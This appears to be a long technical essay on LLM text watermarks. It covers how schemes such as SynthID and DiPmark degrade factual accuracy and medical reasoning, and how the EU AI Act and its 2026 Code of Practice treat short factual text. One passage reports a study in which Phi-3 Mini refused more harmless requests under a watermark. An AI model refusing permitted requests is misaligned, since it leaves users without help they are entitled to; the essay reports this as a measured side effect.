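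A shared key could have affected Ye and colleagues' results even though every question was different. Answers drawn from a passage often use phrases such as "was founded in", and the watermark would favor the same digits after that phrase each time. The 1,000 answers would then provide less information than 1,000 independent ones, and the intervals calculated above would be too narrow. But one key is as likely to help as to harm, so while a shared key might explain a single odd result, such as the rise in flawed reasoning that Rieff and colleagues saw in one model with DiPmark, it can't easily explain 27 losses in a row on three models with different vocabularies.

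### A second test with supplied passages

Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Don't Corrupt the Fact* and found much larger losses for schemes that preserve probabilities. They measured the share of names and numbers in a reference answer that were missing or different in Llama 3.1 8B's answer.

| Watermark | 50 questions from WikiEval | 300 questions from Wiki-Big |
|---|---|---|
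| None | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Green-list rule | 15.4% | 12.9% |
| SWEET | 22.8% | 17.4% |
| Unbiased Watermark | 16.2% | 14.2% |
| DiPmark | 14.5% | 16.1% |

These watermarks ran at the default settings of a public toolkit, so tuning for a high detection rate doesn't explain the figures. Taken at face value, they would mean the guarantee is worthless in practice.

Other figures in the study suggest that the marked and unmarked answers were generated under different conditions. On the larger set, the unmarked text had a perplexity of 14.9, while text from the two probability-preserving schemes had 7.7 and 7.5. A watermark that preserves probabilities can't make text that much more predictable on average, and neither can one that only damages the text. Overlap with the reference answers also fell from 55% to about 15% for both schemes. A different prompt, answer length or sampling setting could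 produce such gaps. The results come from a single run with no second unmarked sample, so they can't separate the watermark's effect from that of the rest of the set-up.

Their repair resembles the token repair of Ye and colleagues, but it puts all names from the source documents on the green list instead of exempting them. It also tells the model to keep the facts. With a different base watermark, the share of lost facts fell from 14.7% to 5.6%. Detection became less reliable because unmarked answers that quote the same sources also contain many green tokens.

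### An experiment that would decide

Researchers should first confirm that the watermark preserves probabilities in the running software. They can give the sampler a fixed choice, such as 90% for 1687 (the correct year) and 10% for 1686, and repeat this with 10,000 keys. If it does, 1687 should come up between about 89.4% and 90.6% of the time. The software should apply the watermark after every other decoding rule and leave repeated contexts unmarked. For SynthID, it should also use two candidates per match. The researchers should then report the resulting detection rate without further tuning.

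The second step is to answer the same 1,000 questions under many keys and generate an equal number of unmarked answers. If answers change as often as they did for the unbiased scheme, using 16 keys per question would narrow the uncertainty from about 2 points to 0.5. Ye and colleagues needed 70,000 to 110,000 seconds on a graphics card for one run at one strength, so 16 runs would take 310 to 490 hours. That is less time than Ye and colleagues spent testing a single watermark across all strengths and models.

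If the marked and unmarked averages agree within half a point, the earlier losses came from tuning or some other part of the set-up. The results for separate keys would still show how much accuracy depends on which key a company picks. If a loss remains, the researchers can replace the keyed numbers with truly random ones without changing the rest of the code. If the loss then disappears, the cause is probably the hash or shared contexts; otherwise, it is probably an error in the sampling code.

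## Whether stable test scores hide damage

Suppose a watermark changes one word in an answer about Newton, so that the answer dates the *Principia* to 1686 instead of 1687. User ratings are unlikely to reveal the error, and the model would still get credit on a multiple-choice exam that asks who wrote the book. Finding the error would require checking each statement in the answer. Researchers who report no loss of accuracy and those who report a serious loss have often used different measures, so some of their results may not conflict.

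### Perplexity

Watermarking papers often judge quality by perplexity, which expresses how well a language model could have predicted the text. For a text of T tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln p)

where p is the probability that the scoring model gives to each token in turn. A text that the model could predict with certainty has a perplexity of 1, and a text with one coin toss of uncertainty per token has a perplexity of 2. Lower scores usually count as better.

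Perplexity depends on how improbable the words are, regardless of whether they make the answer false. In an 80-token answer where the correct year has a probability of 90% and the wrong one 10%, writing the wrong year raises the perplexity by 2.8%. Replacing five words that have a probability of 70% with synonyms at 30% raises it by 5.4%, about twice as much, even though the answer stays correct.

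*Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) uses perplexity but warns that the metric can favour repetitive or overconfident text that lacks factual accuracy. It also uses GPT-4o mini to compare watermarked text with unwatermarked text twice, once in each order, and counts a win only if the two verdicts agree. Tsur and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation of perplexity and add tests of factual recall.

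A low perplexity can be a sign that the watermark has changed the text. *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a perplexity of 10.31 for marked text and 10.55 for the same model without a watermark, and presents the difference as a gain in fluency. But the marked model did no better at mathematics, scoring 93.96% on school word problems against 94.01% for the unmarked model. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* reports that choosing the marked answer with the lowest perplexity restored safe and truthful behaviour no better than choosing at random.

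### Accuracy on mathematics and code

Designers can also build a watermark to limit perplexity directly. In *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) treat watermarking as the problem of maximising the detector score while keeping some measure of damage below a limit. Limiting average perplexity produces a new scheme, the perplexity-limited watermark. To check that the scheme did more than keep perplexity low, they also plotted detection against average accuracy on one set of mathematics problems and two sets of programming problems.

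At a given detection rate, the new scheme kept more accuracy than Aaronson's rule or SynthID, and it also did better than both on perplexity. Accuracy is a stricter test than perplexity because a single wrong token can spoil a calculation or break a program.

However, each curve pairs accuracy on mathematics and code with detection rates from 200-token answers to open-ended questions, which are easier to watermark. A point at 90% detection therefore doesn't mean that a detector would catch 90% of the watermarked mathematics or code solutions. The curves are also weak evidence about factual recall, since a model can solve a word problem without remembering facts such as dates.

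The same group reported each test separately in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026), which is about watermarks that carry a longer message, such as a user ID. Without a watermark, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.8% on school mathematics, 29.8% on harder mathematics, and 46.3% and 53.0% on the two programming tests. Schemes that preserve the model's probabilities matched these scores apart from sampling noise, as the theory predicts. The model's perplexity was much less stable. Even without a watermark, it rose from 3.15 to 4.99 when the researchers raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.

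### A medical exam with stable scores

In July 2026, Rieff and colleagues compared models' exam scores with the quality of the reasoning behind them. They tested five watermarks on 11 language models and seven vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The watermarks were the green-list rule, Aaronson's rule, DiPmark, SynthID and the perplexity-limited watermark, which three of the researchers had helped develop.

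The language models answered 2,000 four-option questions from United States medical licensing exams (MedQA). The vision-language models answered 2,000 five-option questions that came with X-rays, microscope slides or other images (MedXpertQA-MM). Each model had to explain its reasoning before choosing a letter. The researchers ran every question with and without a watermark.

For most combinations of model and watermark, accuracy stayed within the 95% confidence range of the score without a watermark. Llama 3.1 70B scored 91.0% without a watermark and 90.4% with a green-list bias of 4, a bias at which the detector caught 99.1% of its answers. Three language models did clearly worse, including OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model that fell from 73.8% to 54.9% at a bias of 5.

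The settings that preserve probabilities did little harm to exam scores. Averaged over the 13 models with full results, accuracy changed by −0.2 points with SynthID, −0.2 with Aaronson's rule and −0.6 with DiPmark, all within the range of chance. Some individual scores changed more: Llama 3.1 8B lost 5.6 points with DiPmark, and OpenBioLLM gained 2.2 with Aaronson's rule. These runs used the schemes' standard forms, not tuned towards a detection target, so they are better evidence about the guarantee than the losses that Ye and colleagues found at matched detection rates. But an answer letter is a much coarser measure than the individual facts that Ye and colleagues checked.

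A watermark designed to preserve perplexity can still reduce accuracy. At its weakest setting, the perplexity-limited watermark aims to leave average perplexity unchanged, but UltraMedical 70B's accuracy still fell from 86.6% to 80.2%.

Some of the stable scores had little room to fall. Lingshu 7B and MedGemma 4B, two small medical models, answered only about 24% of the image questions correctly without a watermark, and random guessing among five options would give 20%. A watermark could ruin their explanations without lowering the score by more than a few points.

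### Right letters with wrong reasons

To check more than the answer letters, Rieff and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash review each explanation without telling it whether the text was watermarked or which answer was correct. It flagged invented medical terms, real terms used wrongly, contradictions, and confident reasoning from a false premise. For each watermarking scheme, they aimed for the weakest setting at which the detector caught at least 99% of watermarked answers with a 1% false-positive rate.

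With SynthID on Phi-4 14B, a general-purpose model from Microsoft, the share of answers with the right letter but at least one flagged defect rose from 11.4% to 26.3%. Accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. The study's largest increases in invented terms also came from SynthID:

| Model, without a watermark → with SynthID | Accuracy | Invented terms per 100 questions | Misused terms per 100 questions |
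|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 81.4% → 78.2% | 0.3 → 6.9 | 4.1 → 12.1 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 73.6% → 62.2% | 0.0 → 13.6 | 4.5 → 11.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.8% → 90.9% | 0.1 → 0.3 | 1.5 → 1.5 |
| MedGemma 4B (images) | 24.1% → 21.0% | 1.9 → 14.5 | 11.1 → 35.4 |
| Lingshu 7B (images) | 23.9% → 21.8% | 1.5 → 40.7 | 12.1 → 32.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B (images) | 56.2% → 55.2% | 0.3 → 1.1 | 1.7 → 0.8 |

None of these figures comes from SynthID's standard, probability-preserving form, because the researchers used matches of more than two candidates (five for Phi-4) to approach 99% detection.

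Some of the errors are obvious, such as "plutonium channels" for potassium channels. Others would fool most readers. One watermarked answer said that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, keep certain channels in nerve cells open for longer, which is what barbiturates do. Benzodiazepines make the channels open more often. A spelling checker would miss this error, and so would an exam that records only the letter of the chosen answer.

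The counts depend on how accurately Gemini rates medical answers. A physician checked 650 items without knowing which model or watermark had produced them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini and the physician scored 0.75 on invented terms and 0.76 on confident errors, but only 0.42 on misused terms. The evidence for a rise in invented terms is therefore stronger than the evidence for a rise in misused ones. Unlike Hastuti and colleagues, Rieff and colleagues could compare their counts with those for unmarked answers to the same questions.

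In a much smaller check, a clinician gave an overall verdict on each model's answers to five image questions. A rejected answer counted as 1 and a borderline one as 0.5. Lingshu 7B averaged about 0.27 without a watermark and 0.5 to 0.8 with the strongest watermarks. Gemma 4 31B stayed near its baseline of 0.12 with every scheme except the perplexity-limited one, which raised it to about 0.40. With only five answers per setting, only the largest differences are informative.

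One of the main results needs a better baseline, such as how often two unmarked answers disagree. When the marked and unmarked answers were both correct, their explanations of the case were incompatible in up to about 40% of pairs. But on MedGemma 4B the figure was 35% even with DiPmark, which barely changed the number of invented terms. If the model is mostly guessing, two of its unmarked answers might disagree about as often.

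The study's accuracy figures also conflict in places. On the full exam, SynthID cut Llama 3.1 8B's score from 72.8% to 48.4% at the first setting to reach 99% detection, but the reported drop in the audit is only two points. UltraMedical's reported loss with the perplexity-limited watermark is 17, 31 or 40 points, depending on the part of the paper. The Phi-4 figures agree much better, with a loss of 2.2 points on the full exam and 3.2 in the audit.

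### From 48% detection to 99%

Rieff and colleagues repeated the Phi-4 audit at different watermark strengths. With SynthID, most of the damage appeared only at the strongest settings. The last column counts answers that have the right letter but reason confidently from a false premise.

| Candidates per match | Preserves probabilities | Detection rate | Accuracy | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
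| No watermark | – | – | 81.5% | About 12% |
| 2 | Yes | 48.4% | 81.2% | About 13.7% |
| 3 | No | 84.5% | 80.8% | About 13.7% |
| 4 | No | 97.2% | 80.0% | 19.1% |
| 5 | No | 99.1% | 79.3% | 25.0% |

The rate of confident errors rose by about 13 points in all, but by less than two points at the setting that preserves probabilities. The 99% target therefore accounts for most of the damage in the study's best-known result, and an operator who accepted 48% detection would have avoided that part.

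With the green-list rule, by contrast, errors rose steadily as the watermark got stronger, from 14.2% when the detector caught 5.9% of answers to 21.6% when it caught 99.9%. Even 14.2% is about two percentage points above the error rate without a watermark. Either a very weak bias already does some harm, or the unmarked run happened to have slightly fewer errors than usual.

In a weaker model, accuracy alone can show the damage from raising detection to 100%. When SynthID used four candidates instead of two on Llama 3.1 8B, detection rose from 85.9% to 100%, but the exam score fell from 71.7% to 48.4%.

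The target also affects comparisons between schemes, because not all of them reached it. SynthID reached only 93.4% on Llama 3.1 70B, even with six candidates per match. That model's clean audit result is partly due to its own stability, but its watermark was also less detectable.

### DiPmark with one key

The researchers ran DiPmark only in its standard form, which preserves probabilities. Its detection rates on the language models ranged from 25% to 90%, with 59.8% on Phi-4. It did the least damage of the five schemes, partly because they did not tune it to reach 99% detection.

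Even so, the share of Phi-4 answers with the right letter but flawed reasoning rose from 11.4% to 15.0%, which was statistically significant at the 1% level. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points, and invented terms were almost unchanged. Rieff and colleagues note that their audit used a single key, and the guarantee doesn't cover individual keys. An unlucky key could have favoured poor wording in stock phrases that many medical answers share.

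Chance is another possible explanation. The study ran this comparison on 14 models, and at the 1% significance level, at least one would look significant by luck about 13% of the time. But the rate rose for all seven language models, by 1.0 to 3.6 points. Four of those seven are versions of Llama 3 with a common vocabulary, so one key could shift all four rates in the same direction. Among the seven vision-language models, some rates rose and others fell, with an average change of 0.1 points. Testing more keys and repeating the unmarked run would show whether the effect is real.

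### One wrong turn early in an answer

Rieff and colleagues suspect that watermarks do the most harm where a model commits to one reading of the evidence, because the rest of the explanation follows from that choice. They tested this on three image questions by writing the first sentence of the answer and letting the model continue. Each test used 200 pairs of answers with varying keys.

One question concerned a boy with a kidney disease that follows a streptococcal infection. Without a watermark, the model chose the right slide 64.0% of the time. An opening sentence that described a different kidney disease lowered this only to 60.7%, because the model usually detected the conflict with the boy's history. Adding the perplexity-limited watermark to that opening lowered accuracy to 43.5%. In another question, a helpful opening raised accuracy from 35.3% to 53.3%, and adding a green-list bias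 of 3 lowered it to 38.0%.

These effects are large, but the experiment has no scores for watermarked answers without the added sentence, so some of the loss may come from using a strong watermark on hard questions. Both schemes also change the model's average probabilities, so the results don't apply to versions of SynthID or Claude's mark that preserve those probabilities.

### Truthfulness and refusals

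*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* describes another judge-scored test, in which GPT-4o mini rated the truthfulness of written answers to TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. At a temperature of 1, the ratings fell under both the green-list rule and Aaronson's rule, but less under Aaronson's. The losses appeared even on questions with several acceptable answers, such as which animals can add numbers as well as humans.

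In the paper's tests, Phi-3 Mini's refusals of harmless requests rose by 43.5% under Aaronson's rule, while Qwen2 7B's fell by 9.1%. The paper suggests that the rule changes the path an answer takes, even though it preserves the probabilities. But any such changes should balance out over many keys, so the refusal results look more like the effect of one particular key.

A fixed chat template could produce this pattern, much as the fixed "Answer:" did in the yes-or-no test by Ajith and colleagues. If the hash includes the template, a key that happens to favour the opening of a refusal favours it for every user. Rieff and colleagues avoided this problem by hashing only the model's output, which left the first four tokens unmarked.

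Refusals can also distort a count of errors. Phi-3 Mini gave fewer unsafe answers with a watermark, but only because it refused more often. Similarly, a model that says less will make fewer false statements. A test of facts should therefore count the correct statements in each answer as well as the false ones.

### Marking the hidden reasoning

Reasoning models write a long train of thought, which the user often doesn't see, before giving an answer. A watermark can cover both the reasoning and the answer, or only the answer. Rieff and colleagues compared these options on four reasoning models, using the green-list rule with biases of 1, 3 and 5.

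At a bias of 5, watermarking everything made the total output 36% to 69% longer. The models kept revisiting points they had already settled, such as whether a patient's calcium was normal. Gemini rated their reasoning as less efficient and their terminology as less precise, though the final diagnosis usually stayed the same. Watermarking only the answer left the length and ratings almost unchanged.

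| Bias of 5 | No watermark, accuracy | Answer only, accuracy | Answer only, detection | Everything marked, accuracy | Everything marked, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.2% | 58.9% | 96.8% | 57.2% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 97.7% | 82.1% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 92.3% | 90.8% | 92.4% | 89.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 94.6% | 94.1% | 98.8% | 77.1% | 99.5% |

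Qwen3.5 27B is the clearest case for leaving the reasoning unwatermarked. Watermarking the reasoning as well as the answer raised detection by 0.7 points and lowered accuracy by 17 points. Detection used only the final answer in both cases, and Rieff and colleagues attribute part of the gain to longer output. A watermark in the reasoning would be of little use to outside checkers anyway, since they never see that text.

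With answer-only marking at this strength, two of the models lost 1.5 and 2.1 points, so Rieff and colleagues are slightly generous in calling it "essentially free". They also compared only a biased watermark, so their results don't show whether a scheme that preserves probabilities would harm the reasoning too.

Liu and colleagues also treat the reasoning and the answer separately. Their method leaves the reasoning unmarked, picks out its most influential tokens and combines them into a vector that represents the main line of thought. While the model writes its answer, the method gives a larger bonus to green tokens close to that vector. On competition mathematics, Qwen3 32B scored 69.86% with this watermark and 70.03% without one, and the detection AUROC was above 0.99.

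Small differences in their comparison are hard to interpret. EWD changes only the detector, so it should produce the same text as the green-list rule, yet it scored 0.3 and 0.7 points higher on the two mathematics tests. The new method's lead over EWD was no larger than that. SynthID appears to have lost nearly 18 points on competition mathematics. A scheme that preserves probabilities can't cause such a loss on average over keys, so a non-standard setting or a fault in the set-up is the more likely cause.

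Leaving the reasoning unmarked helps a model reach the right conclusion, but the dates and doses the user reads are still in the watermarked part. Liu and colleagues' method may not protect them, because 1686 and 1687 are probably about equally close to a vector representing a discussion of Newton. If only the wrong year is green, it gets the whole bonus.

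## What EU rules ask of text that can hardly be marked

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to mark the text their AI systems generate. The Act makes no exception for short factual answers, although an answer like "Paris" has almost no room for a watermark.

### The wording of Article 50(2)

Puccetti (2026) quotes the rule in full in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, an expert study for the European Commission. It has three parts:

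- Providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text "shall ensure" that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated".
- Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may allow for the limits of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art.
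- The duty does not apply to help with standard editing, to output that leaves the user's input substantially unchanged, or to certain uses in law enforcement.

The third part covers proofreading but probably not question answering. According to *EU AI Act* (2026), a comparison of the rules by the law firm Orrick, the Commission's July 2026 guidelines do not exempt even summaries and translations. An answer that a model puts together from a supplied document would therefore need a mark too.

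The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's August comparison still lists the same duty, so the main change for watermarking was to the timetable. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, while newer systems had no grace period.

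The Omnibus also widened the role of the Commission's AI Office. Under the Omnibus's recitals, the office is the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which should include the Claude and Gemini apps. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) notes that breaches are punishable under Article 99 of the Act.

### A threshold of 200 tokens

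The Act leaves the choice of method to the companies. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in June, gives the details. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own measures are adequate.

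The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. City AM reported in August that xAI, which makes Grok, was the only major language model developer that had not signed (*Even Claude says AI watermarking is no ‘silver bullet’*).

For text, the Code's requirements depend on length and format:

| Text | Invisible watermark | Signed metadata |
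|---|---|---|
| Chat reply under 200 tokens | Not required | Not possible |
| Chat reply over 200 tokens | Required, even if less reliable | Not possible |
| Text in a file, such as a PDF or Word document | Required over 200 tokens | Required |

The 60-word answer about Newton has roughly 80 tokens, so a company that follows the Code doesn't have to watermark it. The drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens because, according to the Code's glossary, current methods can mark text of that length with "at least a basic level of reliability". They expect the number to fall as methods improve, but they don't say what detection rate counts as "basic". The simple detector that Nemecek and colleagues used caught only 39% of open-ended passages of 200 tokens.

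The threshold does not depend on how predictable the text is. Aaronson's list of the first 200 prime numbers is longer than 200 tokens, so a signatory has to watermark it. The same goes for a long table of drug doses.

The Code sets no minimum detection rate for longer text either. Signatories have to measure their error rates and report how accuracy varies with the "length, size, diversity, and semantics" of the content. A serious test would include factual answers, so companies may now have to collect some of the figures that outsiders lack for Claude and Gemini. Authorities can request the documentation, but the Code doesn't require signatories to publish the results.

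The Code also contains no measure on the quality of the output. In the first draft, the European Commission (2025) asked for advice on very short texts because marking them would make them much less useful or lower their quality. The final version addresses this concern only through the 200-token threshold. Above that threshold, signatories have to balance effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability, but not the accuracy of the answers. The watermark must be imperceptible, but readers may not notice a wrong date that it introduces. A company that strengthened its watermark to report better detection could therefore give more wrong answers and still follow the Code.

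### Metadata, logs and fingerprints

Signed metadata is a note attached to a file, with a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. It does not depend on word choice, so a PDF that contains only "Paris" can carry it as easily as a novel can. Puccetti recommends metadata for sensitive text such as AI-generated medical documents, where a changed drug name could do serious harm. However, the note is lost when someone copies the words out of the file, and a chat reply has no file to attach it to.

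The company can also keep a log of everything its model writes and check suspicious text against it. Fingerprinting works similarly but uses a condensed form of the content, which can still match after small changes. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that the first draft of the Code let providers fall back on these methods where neither metadata nor watermarking was reliable, and gives text as the example. Under the final Code, both methods are optional and are not enough by themselves.

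A log can't help with "Paris", for the reason Aaronson gave, but it works much better for a long factual explanation. Even if most of the words are predictable, a person is very unlikely to write the same 300-token passage by chance. Quotations and standard lists are exceptions.

The main drawback of logging is the loss of privacy. Under the Code, a log may contain only the model's output, users must have control over what the company stores, and the company must delete entries once they have served their purpose, after which text can no longer be matched against them. Puccetti expects logs to be most useful in closed systems, such as a school's own AI tool, where teachers could look up what a student had received. This would help with a page of short answers, where no watermark is reliable, but only if the student used the school's tool.

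### Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT

Anthropic marks text from its supported models worldwide, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It warns that text from six of the nineteen models on its list may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature or the top-p or top-k settings, which discard unlikely tokens. The six are Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5.

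This caveat matters for factual text because developers often lower the temperature to get steadier answers, which weakens the watermark on any model.

Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, as can some businesses that have to check their own Claude output. Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still can't test a text themselves. The Code permits this restriction for chat text because detectors "may produce misleading or low-confidence results", but only until more reliable ones are available. Signatories also have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, so that someone with a suspicious text doesn't have to try each company's tool.

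Google started early, and Bergmann (2026) writes in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know* that the company has applied SynthID to the output of all Gemini users since 2024. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* says, slightly more cautiously, that the mark covers most of Google's AI-generated text. When Puccetti checked in August 2025, people had to join a waiting list to get access to Google's text detector.

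OpenAI's plans for text are less clear. It uses SynthID for images and audio, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported in August that OpenAI's watermarking focused mainly on those formats. City AM reported that OpenAI aimed to extend its marking to text but had not said whether it would use the same method as Anthropic. The grace period for OpenAI's older systems has since ended.

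### Correct behaviour or a gap in compliance

A company whose watermark is barely detectable in factual text can argue that the law should accept this. A stronger mark on an answer like "Paris" would require wrong answers, so a rule demanding one would create misinformation despite being meant to protect trust in information. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* takes this view and argues that the law "was written with these limits in mind", citing the feasibility clause and the 200-token threshold. Puccetti also reads the feasibility clause as allowing for the difficulty of marking short text.

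Article 50(2) requires companies to mark their output and make it detectable, and the sentence that sets this requirement doesn't limit it to what is technically feasible. The words "as far as this is technically feasible" come in the next sentence and apply to the quality of the technical solutions. This wording is the first reason to think there is a gap in compliance. The exemption for text under 200 tokens appears only in the Code, which can't change the law, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Orrick notes that the Act does not explicitly exclude very short text and that the Commission's guidelines do not address it.

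The Act also requires output to be detectable but does not specifically require a watermark. According to Orrick, the guidelines let companies combine watermarks with metadata, logs and fingerprints. A company that relies only on a weak watermark has therefore chosen not to use methods that might detect more of its factual text. It could reply that the Act allows for costs, and that recording every conversation would be disproportionate to the benefit of identifying a factual answer, such as one about Newton.

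For a one-word answer, the first reading is much more convincing, because every method fails and the law can hardly require the impossible. For a factual passage of several hundred tokens, the feasibility clause gives a company less protection. Such a passage usually contains some free choices of wording, and a detector that gives them more weight, like the one by Lu and colleagues, can find marks that an ordinary detector misses. A company can reasonably refuse to alter facts to strengthen the signal, but it is harder to justify a detector that fails to use the signal already in the text.

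These readings may change. The European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, and it can impose common rules if it finds a code inadequate, under the amended Article 50 reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*.

### A negative result on a factual passage

Suppose a teacher thinks there is an even chance that a student's answer came from a particular watermarked model. The detector finds nothing. If d is the detection rate for that kind of text and f is the false-positive rate, the chance that the model wrote the answer is now

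(1 − d) / ((1 − d) + (1 − f))

The table applies this formula and the matching one for a positive result to detection rates from the earlier experiments, all at a 1% false-positive rate. The two medical rows use SynthID's standard setting.

| Text | Detection rate | Chance the model wrote it, after a negative | After a positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | At most 1.1% | 50% | 52% |
| Open-ended answers of 200 tokens | 39% | 38% | 98% |
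| Medical explanations by Phi-4 14B | 48.4% | 34% | 98% |
| Medical explanations by Llama 3.1 8B | 85.9% | 12% | 99% |

The teacher learns nothing from the test on a one-word answer, whether the result is positive or negative. On a longer factual passage, a positive result is strong evidence, but a negative one may only lower the odds from one in two to about one in three. To interpret a negative result, the teacher needs the detection rate for factual text of that length. The average rate for essays and stories would make the result look more reassuring than it is.

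The calculation also assumes that the student could have used only one model and left its answer unedited. A text can also test negative if it came from another company's model or a Claude model from before the watermark, if the temperature setting was changed, or if someone heavily rewrote it. Anthropic says that its detector can't confirm that a person wrote a text. The result also doesn't show whether the text is accurate, since a text can contain a wrong date with or without a detectable mark.

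If a regulator tests one of Claude's factual answers and finds no watermark, Anthropic may still have applied one that is too weak to detect. The regulator could generate many different factual answers and score them together. If each answer has an expected z-score of 0.5, a hundred of them should together score about 5, because the score grows with the square root of the amount of text. If the combined score stayed near zero, either the model had almost no choice of wording or the company had switched the watermark off for such answers. The regulator could tell which from the model's probabilities, and under the Code, authorities can request access to the company's marking and detection systems to help them check.
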